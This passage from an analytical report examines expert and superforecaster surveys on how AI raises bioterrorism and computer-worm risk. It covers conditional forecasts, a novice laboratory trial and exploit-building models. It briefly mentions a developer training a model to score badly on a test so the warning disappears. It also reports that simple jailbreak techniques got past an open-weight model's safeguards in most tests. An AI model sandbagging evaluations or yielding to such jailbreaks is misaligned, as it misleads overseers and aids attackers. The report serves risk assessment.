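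FRI approached about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Only about 3% finished. As in 2022, the people most concerned about the danger may have been the most willing to spend the time. The experts who finished are well qualified, but nobody knows how the other 97% would have answered.

FRI's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each expert median. This interval estimates how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts, and it is much narrower than the range of opinion. With 46 answers, it runs roughly from the 17th lowest to the 17th highest, so about two-thirds of the answers fall outside it.

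*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later FRI survey of 77 superforecasters and experts. They estimated the probability of a slightly wider event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that leads to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, while the LLM's test result raised the first panel's median only fivefold.

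The fivefold increase can still be informative. Two people may give very different probabilities of an epidemic because they disagree about how many would-be attackers exist, yet agree that AI would make an epidemic about five times as likely.

### A risk figure tied to a test score

FRI gave the panel 13 capability scenarios. For each one, panellists assumed that LLMs had achieved a given result in the first quarter of 2026, then forecast the risk for 2028. In the scenario that later attracted the most attention, the threshold was the score of the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting virology experiments.

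Developers can't measure the probability of an epidemic, but they can test a model before releasing it, and many already do. According to *2025 in Review*, the annual summary from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their risk frameworks or in the documents they publish with new models. SecureBio also describes the link between test scores and real-world risk as an open question. Without knowing that link, a company whose model outscores a team of virologists can't tell how much it should spend or how long it should delay the release in response.

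Conditional forecasts estimate the link between a model's test score and the risk of an epidemic before anyone knows the score. If a developer and a regulator both accept the 1.5% estimate in advance, they can settle a disagreement about the risk by testing whether the model meets the condition. If they don't both accept it, they at least know that they disagree about the danger and not about the model's abilities.

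The table gives the main expert medians, with the difference from the unconditional forecast in percentage points.

| Assumption about AI | Probability of an epidemic in 2028 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | |
| LLM matches the top team on the VCT | 1.5% | +1.2 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% | +0.95 |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% | +0.1 |

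The 0.3% that FRI calls a baseline is the panel's unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already includes whatever chance the panellists gave to LLMs passing the test. Suppose a panellist forecasts 0.3% overall and 1.5% after a pass, and thinks a pass has a 10% chance. The pass then accounts for 0.10 × 1.5%, or 0.15 percentage points of the total. The other 0.15 points come from the 90% of cases without a pass, so the risk in those cases is 0.15%/0.9, or about 0.17%. For this panellist, a pass multiplies the risk by nine, whereas dividing 1.5% by 0.3% gives only five. The panellist also can't consistently give a pass more than a 20% chance, because 0.20 × 1.5% already comes to 0.3%.

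The 1.5% doesn't measure the effect of troubleshooting advice alone either, because an LLM that passed the test would probably have improved in other ways too. For the same reason, a developer that trained its model to do badly on the test would remove the warning but might reduce the risk very little.

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, reached a similar ratio with a different method in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). Righetti's model has six parameters, including how many people might attempt an attack and how many deaths an epidemic might cause. It covers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five, and it counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The estimated yearly risk of such an epidemic rises nearly sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, if AI crosses two capability thresholds and nobody adds safeguards. This increase corresponds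 to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's estimates and supplied their own, with medians of 0.1% without the new AI capabilities and 0.6% with them. The three ratios of risk with the capabilities to risk without them are close, at five, six and nearly seven, but they are not independent, because the reviewers had Righetti's figures to start from and FRI helped to run the survey. The uncertainty around each figure is also much larger than the differences between them. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with the capabilities runs from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals the central estimate for the risk without them.

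### How much two sets of safeguards would remove

FRI also asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and to forecast the risk with and without safeguards. One set of safeguards would require AI companies to keep the weights of frontier models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private and to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Under the other set, major economies would legally require makers of custom DNA and other nucleic acids to screen customers and orders for suspicious requests.

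In the 50% scenario, the median forecast was 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with both sets. The capability had raised the forecast by 0.95 percentage points from the original 0.3%, and the safeguards lowered it by 0.85 points, removing about 89% of the added risk. Total risk, which includes the original 0.3%, fell by 68%. In the 10% scenario, both sets together also brought the risk back close to 0.3%.

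The 89% is calculated from three separate medians, which may come from three different panellists' forecasts. If FRI had calculated the reduction for each panellist first and then taken the median, the result could have been noticeably higher or lower.

The influenza scenario produced a lower figure than the VCT scenario, which is also odd, because enabling half of non-experts to make a virus seems a more direct step towards an epidemic than a high score on a test. The difference could be noise in a small sample, or the experts may have treated the test score as a sign of wider abilities. A quarter of a percentage point is too small a difference to rank one capability as more dangerous than the other.

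The panel's 0.4% estimate is for a world with both sets of safeguards, which does not yet exist. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) reports that US screening of nucleic acid orders was voluntary for decades. It also describes growing political support for stricter rules, including an executive order from the Trump administration that emphasises enforcement. But a 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center finds that the existing US frameworks improve screening for federally funded research without binding every private supplier. It also finds that AI companies' own safeguards follow no common standard and are vulnerable to competitive pressure. A country with voluntary screening and uneven protection against jailbreaks can't assume that its risk has fallen as far as the experts forecast.

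### The test result that came early

Most of the experts expected LLMs to reach the capabilities the survey asked about between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected LLMs to match top-performing virologists on the VCT after 2030, but in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. LLMs had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

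TIME magazine reported in July 2025 that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the study, had been testing AI systems on the VCT without the panellists' knowledge. The panellists expected the event they were forecasting to be more than five years away, but it happened within months. FRI's 2022 participants had made the same kind of mistake about mathematics and reading tests, though they had to look two or three years ahead.

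Part of the error may come from panellists who had a fair idea of how well LLMs would do but overestimated a top team of virologists. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers ran their comparison with human performance in response to the survey's findings, so the panellists had no result from it to guide them.

### An error about the date and an error about the danger

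The panel was wrong about when an LLM would pass the test, but its 1.5% forecast of the risk after a pass could still be right, because that forecast took the pass as given. A panellist could have given the same answer whether they expected a pass in 2026 or 2040. Conditional forecasts can therefore remain useful even when AI improves faster than the panel expected.

The 0.3% forecast depended on the belief that a pass by early 2026 was unlikely, which turned out to be false. To be consistent, a panellist who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% after a pass should have moved most or all of the way to 1.5% on learning of o3's result.

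TIME drew roughly this conclusion, under a headline about AI making pandemics five times more likely. That went a little further than the forecasts support, because the panel had estimated the risk for 2028, not 2025, and nobody had yet asked its members about o3. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, more cautiously told the magazine that near-term AI capabilities "could meaningfully increase the risk" of an epidemic caused by people.

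An error about the risk is much harder to detect than an error about the date. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 86% (0.985^10) if the yearly risk is 1.5%, and about 97% if it is 0.3%, so ten quiet years would only slightly favour the lower figure. Tests of AI models don't settle the matter either. Stephen Turner, a data scientist who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed them in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner 2026), with particular attention to the gap between their measurements and an estimate of real-world risk.

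The early result gives some reason to think 1.5% was too high for o3. A panellist who expected a pass in 2035 may have pictured an LLM with all the other abilities of a 2035 model, and o3 passed without them. FRI had told the panel to assume a pass in early 2026, which should have prevented this, but it is hard to imagine an LLM passing surprisingly early without also imagining it as more capable in other ways. In a later laboratory trial, novices with access to LLMs did not do significantly better than novices without access, which also suggests that LLMs in mid-2025 gave less practical help than their high test scores implied.

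However, the condition described what LLMs could do in early 2026, while the forecast was for 2028. Forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress before the threshold probably also underestimated how far models would advance in the two years after it. Their 1.5% could therefore be about right for o3 but too low for the models people will use in 2028.

### What later surveys found

FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted, and that this would take months. In September 2026 its website still listed the study as a working paper dated 1 July 2025. By then FRI had also introduced a weekly dashboard of AI models' forecasts of biological and other risks, described in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*.

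The closest thing to a follow-up is the survey by Parry and colleagues, which began in August 2025 or later, at least three months after o3's result. Its median forecast was 0.3%, the same as before the result. The median should have been near 1.5% if forecasters had responded to the result as the first panel said it would. When the organisers later told the forecasters how the laboratory trial had turned out, 65 of the 77 answered again, and their median fell to 0.2%.

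The two surveys are only roughly comparable, because they had different panels and defined the event differently. The second survey's definition was wider, which should have raised its figure, so the definition can't explain why the figure was so low. The second panel's larger share of superforecasters isn't an obvious explanation either, since superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the first survey.

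Some of the new forecasters may not have heard about o3. Others may have heard but decided that the test mattered less than it had seemed to when no model could pass it. People may also overestimate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds, in which case a fivefold increase in their conditional forecasts would become a much smaller one in practice. FRI could distinguish between these explanations by showing the original 68 participants o3's score and comparing each person's new forecast with their earlier conditional forecast.

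## Panel forecasts tested against a laboratory trial

Nobody can check a panel's probability of an epidemic in 2028 until that year is over, and even then one outcome would be weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy. But researchers can test one of the judgements behind the forecast, how much AI helps an untrained person do laboratory work, by giving AI to some novices and not others. Few have done so. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with 10 participants at Los Alamos National Laboratory, such studies are difficult to do well and can take months to plan and run.

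In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a trial with 153 people. It told FRI about the trial that August, and FRI asked 77 forecasters to predict the result before they could know it. The timing was important because people who already know a result tend to believe they expected it. The predictions were part of the survey by Parry and colleagues that also asked about the risk of an outbreak in 2028.

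### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The participants worked in four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it. The scientists who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

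The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, the trial couldn't measure the effect of AI precisely. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

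The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. There were five, the three core tasks and two others, and the AI group did better on four. The largest gap was in growing human cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. Hong and colleagues added an analysis after seeing the results, in which they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect.

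### What the panel expected

FRI's panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares their median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks with the results. The last column shows the second figure divided by the first.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
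| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The median forecaster expected about nine successes in the internet group and 21 in the AI group. The actual results were five successes among 76 people and four among 77. The error for the internet group could be due to chance, because five successes among 76 people are compatible with an underlying success rate of about 3% to 15%, which includes the panel's 12%. Four among 77 are compatible with a rate of about 2% to 13%, so the panel clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. Its forecast of 27% is far above that range, and the superforecasters' 16% is slightly above it.

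It is less clear that the panel was wrong about the ratio. Its medians imply that AI would make success 2.3 times as likely, which is near the top of the trial's confidence interval but inside it. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of only 1.3, almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimate for the three core tasks when they use data from all five tasks. The virologists may therefore have been the most accurate group on how much AI adds, even though they were the least accurate on what novices can do in a laboratory. The forecast ratios are only suggestive because each is calculated from separate medians. The distinction between success rates and their ratio matters to anyone who calculates risk by multiplying a baseline by an uplift factor, because the ratio is that factor.

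Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The virologists' higher forecast for the AI group came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.065. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the panel to see how much the medians depended on who had taken part, the groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. Of the 15 people who were most accurate across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist.

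All 12 questions concerned one trial, so a person who expected little of the novices would have done well on many of them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had also expected less technical change than the specialists did, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. Low forecasts were right again in this trial, but one trial can't show whether superforecasters understood the problem better or just tend to expect less from new technology.

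The trial's designers were less accurate than the panel. To decide how many participants they needed, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. *Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, found that forecasters on average overestimate the effects of treatments, as the designers did. It also found that the average forecast is a fairly good guide to the actual effect. A regulator would therefore have reason to discount a panel's forecast of uplift but not to ignore it.

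### How the risk estimates changed

Three months after the first survey, FRI told the forecasters the trial's results and asked them again about the risk of an outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median among those 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, so the change isn't a result of the other 12 not replying.

Most of the panel had badly overestimated how well novices would do with AI, yet the panel's estimates of outbreak risk fell less than that error might suggest. This is partly because the question covered any human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, including accidents such as a laboratory leak. Novices with chatbots have little effect on the chance of an accident at a professional laboratory, and forecasters learned nothing new about skilled attackers from the trial. They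 cut their estimates of the chance that novices could build a virus from start to finish by noticeably more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

The trial less easily explains why nine people raised their estimates, since it found less uplift than most of the panel expected. They may have been responding to something else in those three months, such as the release of better models. FRI had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the results, so nobody can say exactly how much of the overall change the trial caused.

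The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a median risk of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. Both figures are lower than the full panel's, but the difference is small compared with the disagreement within the group. Before the results, the middle half of the group's estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

Parry and colleagues report that disagreement across the whole panel narrowed after the second survey, with the middle half of the forecasts covering a notably smaller range. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups were still far apart after months of written argument. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 project had said that demonstrations would change their views more than theory would, and a trial is closer to a demonstration than anything those participants had to discuss.

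However, before the second survey, FRI showed the forecasters one another's predictions as well as the trial's results. Some forecasters may have learned from the trial, or from others on the panel who knew more, but some may have changed their estimates only to avoid standing out. The narrower range is therefore weak evidence that the new estimates are more accurate.

### Why a fivefold uplift only doubled the risk

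FRI also asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. In a scenario where 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In a scenario where half of the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

The panel's three figures fit a simple explanation in which risk rises steadily with novices' success rate, starting from a baseline that doesn't depend on novices. They need not mean that the panel thought novices' skills hardly mattered. Between success rates of 5% and 50%, each extra 10 percentage points adds a little over 0.2 points of risk. Extending that line to a success rate of zero leaves a risk of about 0.2%, which would come from accidents, states and skilled people who don't need a chatbot. At a 5% success rate, novices add another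 0.1 points. Multiplying the novices' share by five gives 0.5 points, and adding the 0.2 gives the panel's figure of 0.7%.

This calculation can't prove that forecasters thought about the risk in this way. If they did, they assumed that the risk from novices rises in proportion to novices' success, and their estimate of total risk only doubles because most of that risk comes from other sources. The twofold figure would mislead a regulator who wanted to know how much an AI model adds to the risk from novices.

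The earlier FRI panel had raised its median estimate fivefold on the assumption that a model passed a written virology test. One of the models in the trial, o3, had already passed it. A laboratory trial measures something closer to the danger than a written test does, but the second panel's estimates moved less in response to a hypothetical fivefold uplift in the laboratory than the first panel's had to the assumed test result.

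### Tests on a computer and work at a bench

On written tests, the 2022 participants and the first biology panel made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. However, when Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined a separate set of forecasts about AI progress in 2025, it found only one clear underestimate, of 20 percentage points, on a cybersecurity test called Cybench.

The two kinds of error are compatible, because a model can contain a lot of knowledge that a novice can't use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems, using several of the same models as Active Site. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did even better alone, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could. The review *Artificial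 intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these results with Active Site's and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

About 40% of the AI group in Active Site's trial never uploaded an image to a model, which would have limited how much the models could help them with troubleshooting. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn manual techniques more easily by watching them than by reading about them. If the difficulty of learning techniques from text is the main obstacle, more knowledgeable models won't help novices much.

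A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), points to a different obstacle. It used the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to examine a step in one core task that required no manual skill, choosing the right materials from a list. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, 12 of whom completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. The success rate at the bench was as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

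The models had often given wrong advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, the disappointing result was partly due to a weakness of mid-2025 models that developers have since reduced.

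### What the trial can show about later models

After learning the results, the panel predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, one person is 1.3 percentage points, so most of the panel expected the same number of successes as before, give or take one.

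These forecasts may be too low. They stay very close to the latest result, and forecasters have missed rapid progress on written tests by doing the same. The panel also made them before Rodriguez and colleagues had shown how often the models' own errors held people back. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that model a score of about 61% on the virology test, counting only the questions it answered, compared with 21.6% for human experts. This evidence makes a forecast of almost no change harder to defend, but it does not show that novices would now succeed in the laboratory, since high scores on the same test were a poor guide to the first trial.

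Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, discusses its limits in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so its results were partly out of date before they were analysed. Results also depend on both the model's ability and its users' skill at getting help from it, and that skill may improve for months after a release as people learn and others build tools. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the results of quicker written tests correctly. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, although he expects later ones to be faster.

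The trial also tested only one route to a catastrophe. Its participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than an attacker's, but they had only eight weeks and no experience. A trained biologist with a gap in one area might gain more from AI than a novice who can't recognise bad advice. Righetti thinks trials with experts are essential but much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. There is still no comparable trial to check panels' forecasts of how much AI helps experts.

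## The pilot survey on AI-enabled computer worms

A computer worm is a malicious program that spreads from one machine to another without the attacker breaking into each one. In 2017 two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, scrambled files on hundreds of thousands of computers. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. With FRI, they asked a small panel how much the risk would grow if AI helped more people build such worms. Halstead and Righetti both work at GovAI, where Righetti previously modelled the risk of bioterrorism.

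Destructive computer worms have a historical record, unlike AI-enabled epidemics. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms since 2009 that have damaged data and cost at least $1 billion. From this, Halstead and Righetti estimate a probability of about 13% a year and expected damage on the order of $1 billion a year. Two cases in the same year make a weak base rate, but the biology panels had nothing comparable to check their answers against. The survey's main question also concerned a smaller harm, $10 billion of economic damage rather than a death toll, so the answers are not comparable with probabilities of a global catastrophe.

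### Who answered and what they had to assume

The organisers invited 33 people. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts replied, although two of the experts answered only a shortened version. A second wave in December 2025 and January 2026 drew 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. It let people revise their estimates after Anthropic reported on the misuse of its models for cyberattacks. The organisers also asked what attackers could do in twelve months instead of three. Respondents received a 16-page background paper, which left out the authors' own probabilities.

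The survey concerned "elite exploits". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. An elite one lets an attacker run programs on a distant machine with an administrator's powers, needs no action by the user, and works on more than 10 million systems. The main evidence that most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of such exploits comes from 2017. In April of that year, a group called the Shadow Brokers published several that the US National Security Agency had developed in secret, and within two months attackers had used them in both worms.

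Respondents compared two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, a study at the end of 2025 found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full time for three months, to develop elite exploits. The AI was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it, and had no safeguards. In the second, the baseline, AI did not improve any further.

Unlike the baseline in FRI's first biology survey, this one excludes any further AI progress. AI continued to improve but had not reached the assumed level by the end of 2025, so neither scenario came about and nobody can score either forecast.

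### Multiplying capability, willingness and damage

The study estimated the risk by two routes, a model with several inputs and a direct question about the total. The model divides attackers into five classes: hobbyists, professional hackers working alone, teams of about ten (such as criminal groups), states such as North Korea and Iran, and the leading cyber powers, such as the United States, China and Russia. It uses three quantities for each class:

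- **Capability** is the probability that an attacker in the class could build a data-damaging worm within a year.
- **Willingness** is the probability that at least one attacker in the class would release such a worm if able to.
- **Damage** is the economic cost of an attack.

Respondents estimated capability and willingness. The authors supplied the damage range themselves, $1 billion to $150 billion, because they thought damage depended more on economics than on knowledge of cybersecurity.

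Capability multiplied by willingness gives *pᵢ*, the yearly probability of an attack by class *i*. The probability of at least one attack by any class is then

1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*),

where ∏ means that the terms for all the classes are multiplied together. Suppose there are only two classes, with yearly probabilities of 10% and 5%. The chance that neither attacks is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so the chance of at least one attack is 14.5%. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is $1.45 billion a year. Adding the two probabilities would give 15%, which counts twice the 0.5% of cases in which both classes attack.

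The model covers only the first major attack in a year, because that attack might lead to better defences or inspire imitators. It also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. The formula treats the classes as independent, although a new AI model could help several at once. If attacks by the two classes in the example tended to occur in the same years, the chance of at least one attack would be lower than 14.5%, but no lower than 10%.

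A more serious problem is that the model assumes all members of a class are equally capable, so a capability of 25% means a 25% chance that all of them can build a worm and a 75% chance that none can. In the assumed test result, however, some hackers can develop an elite exploit and others can't. If ten hackers want to release a worm and each has an independent 25% chance of being able to build one, the chance that at least one of them can is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%, but the model would use 25%. It could therefore greatly understate the risk from large classes. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) include one in their models of cyber risk.

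Based on the respondents' estimates, the model implies that the assumed AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. The upper ends of the 90% ranges around the totals are ten to a hundred times the lower ends.

### Asking for the total directly

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the overall risk for 2026 without using the model. The table shows the medians. The two baseline probabilities are calculated from the published increases.

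| Estimate for 2026 | Group | No further AI progress | With the assumed capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion | Experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

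The probability of a $10 billion attack roughly tripled, and Halstead and Righetti summarise the rise in expected damage as two- to fivefold. But they find the baseline damage figures implausible because those figures are about ten times what the historical record suggests.

The survey's method of calculating these totals may explain part of the excess. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage. The organisers multiplied each probability by the damage in that range and added up the results. Respondents could then adjust the total. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone contributes between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, which could be most of the median total. Yet even the bottom of that range of damage is more than six times the paper's rough upper limit of $150 billion for one attack. A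 respondent who entered 0.1% only because zero seemed too confident would have added billions of dollars to the estimate.

The ratios are more robust than the dollar figures, because a person who overstates the risk by the same factor in both scenarios still gives the right ratio.

### What agreement between the two routes proves

The model's estimates and respondents' direct answers both suggest that the assumed capability would increase the risk substantially. This is some evidence that the model's structure is reasonable. If the model had left out a major obstacle that respondents knew about, their direct answers should have shown a much smaller increase than the model did.

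The agreement between the model and the direct estimates is weaker evidence that the increase is real, because the two aren't independent. Both drew on the same small pool of people, who had all read a background paper by the report's authors. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report. The authors' own estimates are close to the panel's, but this doesn't mean much because they moved several of them towards the panel's answers where other evidence was unclear. The model also uses answers from the second wave, which had four experts, while the direct estimates come from the first.

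The two methods' dollar estimates don't agree very well. The direct answers imply that AI would add $52 billion a year in damage according to the median expert and $23 billion according to the median superforecaster, compared with the model's $1 billion to $10 billion. The direct question covered all attacks in the year, while the model covered only the first. This difference probably explains little of the gap if the largest attacks cause most of the damage, as the authors expect.

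### Who would release a worm

Respondents disagreed most about how willing states are to release a worm and how capable mid-range attackers are. The table shows the median probability that at least one attacker in each class would release a data-damaging worm within a year if able to.

| Class of attacker | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
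| Teams of about ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Leading cyber powers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The authors' figure for teams is low because criminal groups have reason to avoid attention. The gang behind Conficker, a worm released in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had spread so far that using it became too risky. The superforecasters thought such teams far more willing and gave them a 25% chance of being able to develop elite exploits, compared with the experts' 1%.

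Multiplying each group's baseline medians and combining the classes with the formula gives a yearly probability of an attack of about 4% for the authors, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. These figures are rough, but they show how widely the groups can differ while still fitting the authors' conclusion that they agree on the order of magnitude. Most of the experts' risk comes from the leading cyber powers, while most of the superforecasters' comes from teams and from states such as North Korea.

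This matters for policy because AI can add little to the abilities of the leading powers. All three groups already gave them about a 95% chance of being able to develop elite exploits. Most of the added risk should therefore come from less capable attackers, whom safeguards are more likely to stop.

The survey asked about two alternatives to releasing an open-weight model without safeguards. Under one, the developer would keep the weights private and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Under the other, selected defenders would have unrestricted access for four months before the open release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk, but individual estimates of the effect varied widely. Some respondents doubted that four months would be enough to find and fix the flaws, and many worried that skilled attackers would steal the weights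 of a private model.

### Small samples and a capability that came early

Halstead and Righetti describe the survey as a pilot and its figures as order-of-magnitude guides. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, and warn against treating them as representative of the field. Because the questions were hypothetical, respondents could not be rewarded for accuracy. They also could not discuss their estimates or revise them after seeing others' reasons, as they would have in a Delphi or IDEA study. The second wave had only four experts, so its median is the average of the middle two answers and could change a lot if one expert were replaced.

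The study also excluded worms that use AI to change their own code as they spread. Mogensen reported in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (June 2026) that researchers had built a prototype that learns as it spreads. A full estimate of the risk from AI-enabled worms would therefore have to include this type.

In the first wave, respondents forecast when AI would reach the assumed capability. The report's summary gives medians of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, although a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Both sets of dates began to look too late in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, whereas its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced only two in several hundred attempts. Ho estimates in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos's ability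 to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Even on trend, AI would have reached the same level by the end of 2026, so an unexpected leap explains only a small part of the error.

Halstead and Righetti don't think Mythos met the survey's condition. None of the exploits Anthropic described had all the features of an elite exploit, and expert teams with large computing budgets, rather than moderately skilled hackers, had produced them. Anthropic had also not released the model to the public without strong safeguards. But Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would meet the condition.

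By September 2026 an open-weight model with similar abilities was available. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but a US government testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

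These results show what models can do on their own, but the survey's condition was about moderately skilled hackers using them. In the biology trials, AI helped novices much more with problems on a computer than with laboratory work. Exploit development is computer work, so AI may help hackers about as much as it helped novices with the computer problems, but only a trial with hackers could show whether a quarter of them would succeed within three months.

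## IDEA and Delphi studies of AI-assisted cybercrime

In 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, ran two studies with cybersecurity experts using the IDEA protocol. Unlike respondents to the worm survey, these experts could discuss and revise their estimates. Both studies asked them to estimate the risk of a particular crime from an AI model's result on a hacking test.

Neither study set a threshold for a catastrophe. The pilot, published in March 2025, estimated a criminal group's chance of completing one step of an attack. The larger study, published that December, estimated the yearly economic damage from one type of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment.

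### Two readings of the same test

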